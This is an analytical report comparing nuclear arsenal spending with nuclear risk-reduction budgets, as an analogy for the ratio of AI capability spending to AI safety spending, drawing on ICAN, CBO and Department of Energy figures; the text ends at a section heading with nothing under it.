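# Nuclear weapons spending and nuclear risk reduction spending as a comparison for AI

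## What the two spending ratios are and what they are used to argue

The nine states that possess nuclear weapons spend far more on building and keeping them than on making nuclear war, nuclear theft and the spread of the bomb less likely. *Premeditated* (2026), the yearly count by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), puts their arsenal spending at about $119 billion in 2025. One US account for nonproliferation, the work of keeping nuclear weapons and their ingredients from spreading, receives about $2.4 billion a year, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. In artificial intelligence, companies likewise spend far more on making AI systems more capable than anyone spends on preventing those systems from doing serious harm.

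A spending ratio expresses such a gap as one number by dividing the dollars spent on building and keeping a dangerous technology by the dollars spent on reducing its danger. The number is easy to get wrong. Dividing $119 billion by $2.4 billion gives about 50, but the first figure covers nine countries and the second covers a single US account. Using only US arsenal spending, which ICAN estimates at $69.2 billion, lowers the ratio to about 29. Adding spending by the other US agencies that work on reducing the danger would lower it further.

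### What the money pays for

Arsenal spending covers building, operating, maintaining and replacing nuclear warheads and the systems that deliver and support them. *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), lists these systems as missile-carrying submarines, land-based intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers, shorter-range aircraft, laboratories, and networks for command, communications and early warning. Modernization is the part of arsenal spending that replaces or upgrades weapons, delivery systems and factories. Nearly every US delivery system will need refurbishing or replacing over the next two decades. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 4,000 of them were on missiles or at bases with aircraft,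 and over 2,000 of those were on high alert.

Nuclear risk reduction spending pays for arms control, verification, nonproliferation, and related research and advocacy. Arms control means agreements that limit what states may build or deploy. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 and has no successor. Verification means checking that a state keeps its commitments, through inspections, monitoring and sensors. The Department of Energy, for instance, supplies detectors that spot nuclear explosions from space, and it is refurbishing a facility at its Pantex site to test ways to monitor warheads under future treaties. Nonproliferation includes converting research reactors so that they no longer run on highly enriched uranium, catching smugglers, and reviewing thousands of export license applications.

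Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ties the term to training runs that are larger than any before (10^26 arithmetic operations at that point) and that may threaten national and international security. By this definition, the frontier moves whenever a company trains something larger, so "frontier AI spending" bought quite different things in 2020 and 2026. This problem hardly arises with spending on warheads.

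*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, illustrates the difference between capability and safety with a language model. The model's ability to give out information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give specific details about building a bomb is a safety mitigation. AI safety spending covers mitigations like this one, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), testing, and public oversight bodies. The workshop's list of safety measures also includes delaying a release until the safeguards are ready, which is hard to count as spending because the company gives up revenue without increasing its safety budget.

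Capability investment covers chips, data centers, research, training and the cost of running models at scale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among safety, capability and serving customers. Serving customers doesn't clearly fit either category of a two-way split, but it belongs with capability investment because it is more like operating an existing arsenal than reducing danger.

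### Narrow, middle and broad counts

No accounting standard defines what counts as risk reduction in either field. The three counts below were created for this comparison so that the nuclear and AI figures cover the same kind of work. Neither governments nor AI companies report their spending this way.

The narrow count includes only work whose sole purpose is to reduce risk. Examples include testing ways to verify warheads under a future treaty and researching how to detect whether an AI model is deceiving its developers.

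The middle count adds programs whose main purpose is risk reduction but which also do other things. One example is the Department of Energy's nonproliferation account, which funds emergency response and help for American companies selling reactors abroad, as well as securing dangerous material. An AI counterpart would be a government institute that tests models for dangerous abilities and also advises ministries on how to use AI. The nonproliferation account also supports experts who evaluate frontier AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge, so the same money could mistakenly be counted in both denominators.

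The broad count also includes safety work built into the weapon or the product. One nuclear example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops an unauthorized person from arming a warhead. The AI equivalent is training a commercial chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

Switching from a narrow to a broad definition of risk reduction spending changes both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The arsenal total already includes money for warhead locks, so that money must be subtracted from the numerator and added to the denominator. If B is all spending on building and keeping the technology, S is separate spending on risk reduction, and x is the spending on safety work inside B, the ratio changes from B / S to (B − x) / (S + x). A hypothetical program that spends 100 on weapons, including 10 on safety features, and 2 on separate risk reduction has a ratio of 50 under the narrow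 definition and 90 / 12, or 7.5, under the broad one, even though its spending is the same. Comparing a narrow nuclear ratio with a broad AI ratio could therefore show a large difference that comes entirely from the definitions.

### Three uses of a ratio

The commonest use is to show neglect: a problem gets so little money that the next dollar should do unusual good. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours reasoned this way in 2022, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. It estimated that about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to advancing capabilities, and that only around 300 people worked directly on the problem. (The organization has since replaced the article, as Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explained.)

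The argument from neglect assumes that the safety total leaves little out, that returns diminish because the best projects are funded first, and that good projects still need money. None of these assumptions involves capability spending, the top figure in the ratio. 80,000 Hours' companion article on nuclear war, *Nuclear weapons*, compares yearly philanthropic spending on nuclear risk, about $30 million, with the roughly $100 million budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. The film's budget only makes the philanthropic sum feel small, and capability spending has the same role in an argument from neglect. It matters further only if it makes the danger worse, which is a separate premise.

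Others use a ratio to argue directly for a bigger safety budget. According to *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, anyone who spends 8,000 times as much on the military as on AI alignment must believe that military risk is 8,000 times greater than AI risk. An earlier version, *A better statement on AI risk*, gives the amounts behind the ratio: $800 billion a year for the US military and less than $0.1 billion for AI alignment and safety. It then cites forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills one person in ten. The median was 2.1% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and between 5% and 12% among AI experts.

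The argument depends on the premise that spending should be proportional to risk. One commenter in the discussion *Why does the US spend less than $0.1 billion/year on AI alignment/safety?* objected that risk alone is a poor way to decide budgets. That seems right, because a modest danger with a cheap remedy may justify more spending than a grave danger that money cannot reduce. The same discussion contains a fair reply to doubts that alignment research works, which is that a 50% chance of success halves the expected benefit per dollar but does not bring the ideal budget to zero. But this reply makes the right budget depend on how well the money works, which the ratio does not measure.

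Two other arguments for more money avoid the problem. *Garamendi laments nonproliferation cuts, pits ‘sinkhole’ in $5.5 billion extra for weapons* (Salem, 2025) reports that John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, thinks the extra weapons money in the White House budget would do more good in nonproliferation or in studying how plutonium ages. His claim is about how much good the next dollar would do, so a person could accept it without knowing the ratio. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a calculation that does not include capability investment. He starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is.

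Finally, some use the nuclear record to predict AI spending. They argue that states have kept spending far more on arsenals than on reducing nuclear risk, so AI will settle into the same pattern. This reasoning works only if the causes of the nuclear gap also operate in AI, the nuclear ratio is reasonably stable over time, and both ratios measure the same things.

Few writers make the forecast explicitly. More often they borrow nuclear institutions and strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, adapts nonproliferation to AI by proposing tight control of chips, research secrets and trained models. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it can be a good one even if AI and nuclear spending follow different patterns.

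There are reasons to expect that they will. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Recurring differences include AI's many civilian uses, the speed of its development, the lack of agreement about its risks, and the dominant role of private industry, whereas nuclear technology began under state control. Ownership probably matters most for a spending forecast. Governments set arsenal budgets, while investors and customers pay for much of AI and have different reasons than a defense ministry for spending more or less.

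The kind of danger may also differ. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's center for international security (CISAC), argues that nuclear winter, with its slow and complex effects, is a better comparison than sudden nuclear attack. Jones is drawn to controlling advanced AI through international agreements, but he told Stanford GSB (2026) that containing it may be harder than preventing nuclear war because so many people might have access to the "red button."

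### Who has set the figures side by side

The nuclear side of the comparison is older. Schwartz and Choubey (2009), in *Nuclear Security Spending*, tried to assemble a complete US nuclear budget from public documents and interviews, because the government had never tracked one. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013) listed threat reduction and arms control separately from nuclear forces. For AI, some writers count people instead of dollars. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

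The nuclear article from 80,000 Hours comes closest to joining the nuclear and AI halves of the comparison. It compares about $30 million in philanthropic spending on nuclear risk with at least $50 million for preventing an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours still judges nuclear risk probably less neglected than AI, because governments also spend money on it. It guesses that they spend something like $10 billion a year, then reduces this to $1 billion because most of the work does not address large-scale nuclear war. 80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the figure, and the reduction alone would change a spending ratio tenfold.

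| Source | Spending on top | Spending on the bottom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Choubey | US arsenal, fiscal 2008: 56% of $52 billion | Preventing proliferation: 10% of $52 billion | 5.6 |
| CBO, 2013 | US nuclear forces, 2014: $23.1 billion | Threat reduction and arms control: $3.2 billion | 7.2 |
| 80,000 Hours, on nuclear war | Modernization at the US warhead agency: $19.8 billion | Nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism at the same agency: $2.5 billion | 7.9 |
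| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | AI capabilities, 2020: "billions" | Reducing the worst AI risks: $50 million | 40 or more, if "billions" means at least two |
| *A better statement on AI risk* | The entire US military: $800 billion | AI alignment and safety: under $0.1 billion | Over 8,000 |

Only the last result is stated in its source; the others come from dividing the published amounts. The first three results look similar but measure different things, because the warhead agency's budget excludes the Pentagon's spending on missiles, submarines and bombers. The 8,000 is not a spending ratio as defined above, because its numerator and denominator are for different technologies.

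No published work appears to have calculated both ratios using matching definitions. Doing so requires totals for spending on nuclear arsenals, nuclear risk reduction, AI capability and AI safety. With these totals, we can calculate both ratios under each definition and then test the argument's premises: whether spending on arsenals and AI capability creates risk, what risk reduction money can buy, and how much safety spending is enough.

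## Counting what nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals

ICAN's yearly count, which began in 2020, is the only annual estimate for all nine nuclear-armed states. For the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) also publishes a ten-year projection. The two sources overlap only on US spending in fiscal 2025, where their figures differ by $3.3 billion.

### The estimate for all nine states

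ICAN puts the 2025 total at $118.8 billion, $16.8 billion more than in 2024. It describes this as a rise of 19%, but $16.8 billion is 16.5% of the $102 billion that its figures imply for 2024. The 19% probably comes from comparing the 2025 total with the 2024 total ICAN published a year earlier, just over $100 billion, which used older exchange rates.

| State | ICAN estimate for 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of military spending | Basis of the estimate |
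|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion | +22% | 7% | Pentagon request plus amount authorized for warhead work |
| China | $13.5 billion | +7% | 4% | Assumed share of military spending |
| United Kingdom | $12.6 billion | +17% | 14% | Published accounts, less conventionally armed submarines |
| Russia | $9.5 billion | +6% | 5% | Estimate for 2021, raised by 6% a year |
| France | $7.7 billion | +8% | 11% | Budget for nuclear deterrence |
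| India | $2.8 billion | +12% | 3% | 46% of a research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | $1.5 billion | +18% | 10% | Assumed share of military spending |
| Israel | $1.2 billion | +2% | 3% | Assumed share of projected peacetime military spending |
| North Korea | $0.7 billion | +4% | 6% | Assumed share of an assumed military budget |

The figures for 2025 do not all cover the same period. The US figures are for the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025, the British for 2024–25, and the Indian for 2025–26.

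### The three states that publish budgets

The US president requests an amount for nuclear weapons, Congress authorizes programs in one law and provides the money in another, and agencies then pay it out, sometimes over several years. Budget authority, the amount that Congress allows an agency to commit, can differ from both the request and the eventual payments.

The US estimate adds two numbers from different stages of the budget process, and neither is actual spending. The first is the $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for "Nuclear Enterprise Modernization," and the second is $20 billion for warhead work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. ICAN describes the $20 billion as money that Congress allocated, but it cites the annual defense authorization act, which does not itself provide funding, as the Congressional Research Service's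 *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) explains.

The difference between the amount requested and the amount available can be large for a single program. The Pentagon requested $3.7 billion for Sentinel, the planned replacement for the land-based Minuteman III missile. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (2025), Congress cut this to $3.2 billion and the Pentagon then moved another $1.2 billion to other programs. That left about $2 billion, a little over half of the request.

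The Pentagon's "nuclear modernization" heading is also misleading, because the six weapon systems that the Department of Defense (2024) lists under it add up to $22.2 billion, less than half of the $49.2 billion request. *U.S. Nuclear Costs, Projections Continue to Rise* (Liang, 2024) describes the whole request as money for operations, sustainment and modernization. Treating all $49.2 billion as the price of new weapons would therefore overstate how much the United States is investing in them.

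The 22% rise in US spending mostly reflects the difference between two budget requests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2025 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2024) gives the Pentagon's nuclear request for the previous year as $37.7 billion. The $11.5 billion increase from that request accounts for nearly all of the $12.4 billion rise that ICAN reports for the United States. The six listed systems account for only $3.5 billion of the $11.5 billion, driven mainly by the request for the new Columbia-class missile submarine, which rose from $6.2 billion to $9.9 billion. Some of the remaining $8 billion could reflect a change in what the Pentagon counts as nuclear spending.

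The British estimate comes closest to money actually spent, because it starts from the defense ministry's annual accounts. These show £10.9 billion for the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the organizations that run and renew the country's nuclear forces. The enterprise also pays for submarines that have nuclear reactors but carry no nuclear weapons, and ICAN subtracts their cost in three parts:

- £356 million for maintenance. The ministry spent £594 million on supporting ten submarines in 2022–23, and six of the ten were conventionally armed, so ICAN takes 60%.
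- £353 million for building Astute-class submarines.
- £615 million for SSN-AUKUS, a future class.

This leaves £9.6 billion, or $12.6 billion. The maintenance share is a rough guess, since a missile submarine may cost more to maintain than an attack submarine, but even a large error in it would change the result by only 2% or 3%.

France's published budget for nuclear deterrence, €6.9 billion in 2025, covers warheads, missiles and submarines but not the Rafale, a fighter that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. ICAN adds nothing for the Rafale because France does not publish the cost of the aircraft's nuclear role. The US figure, however, includes the full price of a new bomber that also has both roles, so the method is inconsistent across countries.

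### The six states that do not

ICAN estimates China's nuclear spending as 4% of its total military spending, which SIPRI puts at $338 billion. The 4% comes from a 2011 estimate by Global Zero and a 2020 report by Reaching Critical Will, both disarmament groups. Because ICAN keeps the share fixed, the 7% rise in its estimate reflects only the growth of China's military budget, not any change in the share spent on nuclear weapons.

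ICAN also used to estimate Russia's nuclear spending as a fixed share of its defense spending. A 2018 SIPRI study found that the share was about 13% in 2010 and 2016, and ICAN applied that percentage until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian military spending then rose sharply, mostly for conventional war. ICAN now starts from its 2021 estimate and adds 6% a year. The 6% is the growth between 2021 and 2022 in the budget line for the "nuclear weapons complex," which covers only part of Russia's nuclear spending. Dropping the fixed share was sensible, but one year's growth in one budget line is weak evidence for a four-year trend.

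ICAN estimates India's spending with a method that the Stimson Center, a US think tank, devised in 2016. An Indian parliamentary report from that year showed that 46% of the military research organization's budget went to delivery systems that can carry nuclear weapons. ICAN applies the 46% to the current budget and gets ₹123 billion. It then doubles the result, reasoning that about half of US nuclear spending goes to delivery systems and that India's probably divides the same way. The US share is consistent with the Congressional Budget Office figures for 2025, in which the Pentagon's delivery systems account for 47% of the total. The assumption about India has much less support, because India has a far smaller arsenal and cheaper labor.

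Pakistan's 10% has better support, since a 2016 parliamentary report gave 9.8%. For Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, ICAN uses 5%, an average for nuclear-armed states. It applies this to what Israel's military budget would have been if it had kept growing at its pace before the Gaza war, which gives 4.2 billion shekels for 2025. In 2014 an Israeli defense official said that 4.5 billion shekels of that year's budget went to "special means," which the historian Avner Cohen reads as a euphemism for large secret projects such as nuclear weapons. ICAN cites this to show that 5% is reasonable, but if Cohen is right and most of the money was for nuclear weapons, the 2025 estimate is probably too low.

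The North Korean figure is the product of three estimates: South Korea's figure for the North's national income, a think tank's judgment that 35% of income went to the military in 2009, and Global Zero's judgment that 6% of military spending went to nuclear weapons in 2011. Any of these could be badly wrong. But the amount is so small that tripling it would add only about 1% to the world total.

### How much the assumptions matter

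These six states account for about $29 billion, a quarter of the total. The figures for the other $90 billion come from budget documents, although the US figures are planned amounts.

China and Russia are the only countries for which a different assumption would noticeably change the world total. The United States, Britain and France, which publish figures, devote between 7% and 14% of their military spending to nuclear weapons, so 8% for China is within their range. At 8%, China would spend $27.1 billion, raising the world total by 11% to $132.4 billion. Returning to 13% of military spending for Russia would give about $24.8 billion and a world total of $134.1 billion. ICAN has good reason to think that 13% is now too high, so these Russian figures are closer to an upper limit than to an alternative estimate.

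| Assumption | World total for 2025 | US share |
|---|---|---|
| As published by ICAN | $118.8 billion | 58% |
| China at 8% of military spending | $132.4 billion | 52% |
| Russia at 13% of military spending | $134.1 billion | 52% |
| Both changes | $147.6 billion | 47% |

ICAN states that the United States spends more on nuclear weapons than the other eight nuclear-armed states combined. This still holds if either change is made alone, but not if both are made. If the other estimates stayed the same, China would have to spend almost 10% of its military budget on nuclear weapons for the statement to be false.

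Exchange rates add an error that is harder to measure. ICAN converts local currencies at average 2025 rates, but engineers and factory workers earn much less in China, Russia and India than in the United States, so a dollar of spending there probably buys more weapons work. The dollar totals are still right for a spending ratio, but they don't measure military strength.

### ICAN's position and what it leaves out

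ICAN is a disarmament campaign, and in its report it urges governments to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It calls the spending "premeditated mass murder" and compares it with the cost of ending hunger and of running the United Nations. ICAN's views are much easier to see in these comparisons than in its calculations. It has a motive to prefer large numbers, but several of its choices lower the total. It abandoned the 13% share for Russia, removed wartime growth from Israel's budget, subtracted the British attack submarines and left out the Rafale.

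Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed the method, calls the findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don’t Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem* and blames government secrecy for the need to rely on news reports and regional experts. She also writes that the weapons would remain dangerous even if the nine states halved their budgets. Her case for disarmament therefore does not depend on whether the total is $119 billion or $148 billion.

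The total excludes environmental cleanup and compensation for people harmed by nuclear use and testing. It also excludes what countries such as Germany and Italy spend on hosting US nuclear weapons. ICAN tried to estimate that spending for 2024 and found it nearly impossible. Global Zero calculated in 2011 that a "full" cost would be more than 50% higher than the cost of the weapons alone. The full figure is unsuitable for a ratio of weapons spending to risk reduction spending, because it includes missile defense and nuclear threat reduction, and money for reducing risk would then be counted on both sides of the ratio.

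ICAN also reports that 25 companies earned at least $38 billion from nuclear weapons work in 2025 and hold at least $401 billion in outstanding contracts. Neither amount should be added to the total, because government budgets already include payments to contractors and some of the contracts run for decades.

### The ten-year projection for the United States

The law requires CBO to estimate the ten-year cost of US nuclear forces every two years. Its April 2025 estimate for 2025 to 2034 is $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. Of that, $817 billion is the cost of carrying out the plans in the 2025 budget request if every program stays on budget. CBO adds the other $129 billion because weapons programs usually go over budget.

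| Category | 2025, billions of dollars | 2025–2034, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 17.4 | 228 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 9.2 | 140 |
| Bombers, nuclear share | 5.7 | 65 |
| Other long-range nuclear activities | 1.9 | 21 |
| Shorter-range weapons | 0.8 | 15 |
| Warhead laboratories and factories | 16.7 | 193 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 14.1 | 154 |
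| **Planned total** | **65.9** | **817** |
| Expected cost growth | – | 129 |
| **Total** | **65.9** | **946** |

These figures are from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. CBO identified the budget lines for nuclear programs and used the departments' plans for the first five years. It projected later spending on each program from its production schedule and, where the Pentagon had published one, its total cost. For personnel and maintenance, CBO assumed that activity would stay at its 2029 level and that costs would grow slightly faster than inflation.

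Modernization accounts for $460 billion, or 56%, of the $817 billion in plans. Of the modernization money, $309 billion is for delivery systems and their warheads, $72 billion for warhead factories and laboratories, and $79 billion for command, communications and early warning. The other $357 billion in plans pays for operating and sustaining the forces, including minor upgrades to existing systems. The 56% is a ten-year average and excludes the allowance for cost growth. A spending ratio that counted only modernization would be a little over half as large as one that counted all arsenal spending, so readers need to know which one a writer has used.

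Bombers are the hardest item to divide because most of them also carry conventional weapons. CBO counts 25% of the cost of the B-52 and the new B-21 as nuclear, along with all of the cost of the B-2 and of nuclear-capable cruise missiles. It chose 25% after talking to operational staff and looking at how the Air Force organizes its bombers. Counting the B-52 and B-21 in full would raise the bomber total from $65 billion to $149 billion and the overall projection to $1,040 billion. The full cost overstates what the United States would save by giving up nuclear weapons, since it would probably keep a bomber fleet anyway. But the nuclear mission needs whole aircraft, so the 25% share understates the cost of the forces it depends on.

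The projection omits several related costs:

- general military overhead
- dismantling retired warheads and cleaning up old production sites
- missile defense
- efforts to stop proliferation, comply with arms control treaties and verify that other countries comply.

For a spending ratio, leaving out the last of these is an advantage, because it keeps most risk reduction money out of the numerator.

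The projection also leaves out part of the Sentinel overrun. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the program to cost $78 billion. By July 2024 its estimate had risen 81%, to $141 billion in 2020 dollars. Most of the recent growth comes from rebuilding silos and launch centers, not from the missile. CBO worked from a December 2023 estimate that already included $29 billion of the $63 billion increase. It left out the other $34 billion because the Pentagon was still restructuring the program. A Reuters report by Landay is therefore only partly right in saying that the CBO total does not include the overrun.

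The missing $34 billion cannot simply be added to the $946 billion, because it covers the whole life of the program and some of it will be spent after 2034. Delays may lower Sentinel's costs in the early years while raising the cost of keeping the old missiles in service. The $129 billion allowance might cover some of the overrun, but it adds only 16% to planned costs and is based on average cost growth in past programs, which Sentinel has already far exceeded.

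Breaking Defense's *America’s nuclear arsenal to cost $946B over next decade, government report reveals* (2025) emphasized that the projected ten-year total had risen 25% in two years, from $756 billion. About a third of the $190 billion increase comes from moving the ten-year window, which drops 2023 and 2024 and adds two expensive years at the end. Planned costs for the eight years that both projections cover rose by $93 billion, or 17%, which is a better measure of how much more expensive the plans have become.

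### Reconciling the two US figures

For fiscal 2025, CBO counts $65.9 billion and ICAN $69.2 billion. The gap comes from two differences that partly offset each other.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figure for the Department of Energy is about $1 billion higher, at $21.0 billion compared with $20 billion. CBO includes roughly $600 million for federal salaries, which the NNSA budgets separately from its weapons work. It also counts the department's work on reactors for missile submarines. These two probably explain the whole difference.

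ICAN's figure for Pentagon spending is $49.2 billion, $4.4 billion more than CBO's $44.8 billion. The B-21 bomber could account for most of this gap. The Pentagon lists it at its full $5.3 billion, while CBO would count only about $1.3 billion under its 25% rule, a difference of $4 billion.

The match is less exact than it looks. The Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request* also includes upgrades to older bombers in the $49.2 billion, which would widen the gap. The same presentation puts $4.7 billion for missile warning under space programs, whereas CBO counts $6.7 billion of early warning (a borderline item) as nuclear, which would narrow the gap. These differences must largely offset one another, but the presentation does not break down the $49.2 billion in enough detail to show by how much.

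The agreement between the two figures is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rest mainly on the March 2024 budget request and would share any error from treating the request as spending. The comparison does show that two quite different ways of classifying programs produce totals within 5% of each other.

The CBO figure is better for a US ratio because its categories are explicit and it excludes nonproliferation and verification. ICAN is the only source for all nine states. Replacing its US figure with CBO's lowers the world total to about $115.5 billion, a much smaller change than doubling China's share would make.

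### More recent figures

CBO has not published a newer projection of nuclear forces' costs, and the next one is due in 2027. Two of its 2026 reports cover other weapons. One estimates the 20-year cost of missile defense, which CBO excludes from its nuclear total (AP, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). The other covers a new class of warship (Barrett, *Trump-class battleship program will cost $275 billion, CBO report says*, 2026).

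Budget requests have since risen well above the 2025 level. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the nuclear weapons request at $87 billion for fiscal 2026 and $98 billion for fiscal 2027. The 2027 request includes $71 billion for the Pentagon and $27.4 billion for the Department of Energy, and part of the money depends on a separate budget bill. Counted the same way, the fiscal 2025 request was $69 billion.

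The CBO projected that planned budgets would rise more slowly, to a peak of $91 billion in 2031. The 2027 request already exceeds that peak. Differences in definition explain some of the excess, but they came to only about $3 billion in 2025. If Congress provides most of the money, the ten-year total of $946 billion will probably be too low.

France is planning increases too. President Macron announced in March 2026 that the country would enlarge its arsenal, and the government then added €36 billion to its military spending plan for 2024 to 2030. ICAN assumes that 13% of the revised plan, or €58.4 billion, will go to nuclear weapons. That is an average of €8.3 billion a year, compared with €6.9 billion in 2025.

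## Counting what is spent on reducing nuclear risk

No organization publishes a world total for nuclear risk reduction spending, so anyone who wants one has to add up separate budgets. The US Department of Energy and the Pentagon have the largest known budgets for this work. Two international agencies in Vienna check whether states keep their nuclear commitments, and private foundations pay for research and advocacy. Other governments also run programs, and their spending is the largest omission from such a total.

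International agencies get most of their money from member governments, so the count includes what the agencies plan to spend but not what governments pay them. Including both would count the American share of the inspectors' budget twice. This report converts euros to dollars at $1.12 per euro, the rate implied by ICAN's figures for the French arsenal, so that both sides of a later ratio use the same exchange rate.

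The US figures are budget authority for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The international figures are for calendar 2026, and ICAN's arsenal total is for 2025. This mismatch matters little because the largest item in the count, the Department of Energy's nonproliferation account, barely changed, from $2.40 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.37 billion in fiscal 2026.

### The US nonproliferation account

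The account belongs to the NNSA, which also builds US warheads. The administration has requested $2.39 billion for fiscal 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the House and Senate armed services committees approved that amount in their drafts of the annual defense authorization act. The fiscal 2026 figure is firmer, because an authorization act does not itself provide funding.

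The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which makes the case for the request to Congress, divides the account into these lines:

| Line | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material management and minimization | $328 million | $266 million (−19%) | Converting research reactors, removing weapons-usable material from civilian sites, managing surplus plutonium |
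| Global material security | $525 million | $391 million (−26%) | Guarding nuclear and radioactive material against theft, catching smugglers |
| Nonproliferation and arms control | $212 million | $214 million (+1%) | Support for international inspectors, export reviews, verification methods, nuclear trade agreements |
| Research and development | $809 million | $819 million (+1%) | Sensors for nuclear explosions, ways to detect foreign weapons programs, forensics, laboratory skills |
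| Construction | $10 million | $0 | A plutonium disposal project, now ending |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | $531 million | $686 million (+29%) | Emergency teams, expertise in disabling nuclear devices |
| Pensions, less money left from earlier years | −$48 million | $14 million | – |
| **Total** | **$2,367 million** | **$2,390 million (+1%)** | |

The total is nearly flat because a $154 million increase for counterterrorism and incident response offsets most of a cut to nonproliferation. The first five lines, which the department groups as nonproliferation programs, fall by 10%, from $1,884 million to $1,690 million.

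Most of the increase goes to counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, which includes the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. The team's scientists and technicians search for nuclear devices, work out how to disable them and measure contamination after an accident or attack. They also help protect big public events such as the 2026 World Cup, according to the Congressional Research Service. This work reduces risk once someone may already have a device, whereas the budget lines being cut are meant to keep attackers from getting bomb material.

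The Department of Energy attributes much of the 10% cut to timing. Congress gave several programs more in fiscal 2026 than the administration had requested, and they will spend the extra money on projects that run into 2027. By this account, the entire $135 million cut to global material security is a one-year adjustment, and so is most of the $25 million cut to reactor conversion. That is hard to accept in full, because the department's own projections put global material security at $398 million in fiscal 2028 and $423 million in 2031, well below the $525 million it received in 2026. The projections just add 2% a year to the 2027 request, so they are weak evidence of what the government will do, but they include no plan to restore the money.

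The cut to plutonium management, from $147 million to $79 million, reflects a change in policy rather than timing. Until 2025 the United States was diluting surplus weapons plutonium and burying it. An executive order in May of that year halted the program, except for work needed to meet the department's legal commitment to remove plutonium from South Carolina. Disposal equipment at Los Alamos will now help make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, and equipment from the canceled disposal project will go to a pit factory at Savannah River. Funding for the Los Alamos work moves from the nonproliferation account to the weapons account. In a ratio of weapons spending to risk reduction spending, such a transfer raises the numerator and lowers the denominator.

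### How much of the account has another purpose

Several lines do two jobs, and the Department of Energy is open about it.

- Sensors for nuclear explosions cost $309 million in fiscal 2026. The satellites that carry them watch for secret tests, but they also serve what the department calls "operational nuclear warfighting," since commanders in a nuclear war would want to know where bombs had gone off.
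- Proliferation detection, at $300 million, develops ways to spot foreign weapons programs. The results go to military planners and intelligence agencies as well as to people working on nonproliferation.
- Reactor conversion and uranium supply, at $143 million, replaces bomb-grade fuel in research reactors. It also turns government uranium into fuel for commercial companies that are developing new reactors.
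- International nuclear security, at $86 million, protects foreign sites from theft and sabotage while helping US companies design reactors that foreign customers will consider secure.
- Civil nuclear cooperation, at $61 million, supports the agreements that allow US companies to export nuclear technology. The State Department is negotiating 20 new ones.

Together these come to $899 million, or 38% of the account. They should be counted separately from work whose only purpose is to reduce nuclear risk. But subtracting them all would be wrong, because a sensor that can detect a secret test reduces risk no matter who else uses its data.

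Radiological security is a $258 million part of global material security. It protects or replaces strong radioactive sources, such as the cesium in machines that irradiate blood for hospitals, so that nobody can use them in a dirty bomb. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It could make part of a city unusable and cost billions of dollars, but it is not a nuclear weapon, and arsenal spending has no obvious connection to it.

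Very little money goes to checking limits on existing arsenals. The budget line for nonproliferation and arms control is $212 million, of which $103 million is for monitoring and verification. That $103 million also helps international inspectors track nuclear material in 190 countries, supports the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program after the US military operations there, and pays for some work on chemical weapons. Methods for verifying warhead limits with Russia or China receive part of the rest of the $103 million, but the department does not report that amount separately.

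The account understates the cost of its programs because it leaves out the salaries of federal staff, which the NNSA pays from a separate $525 million account that covers the whole agency. The omitted amount is probably small, since contractors at the national laboratories do most of the work.

### The Pentagon and the State Department

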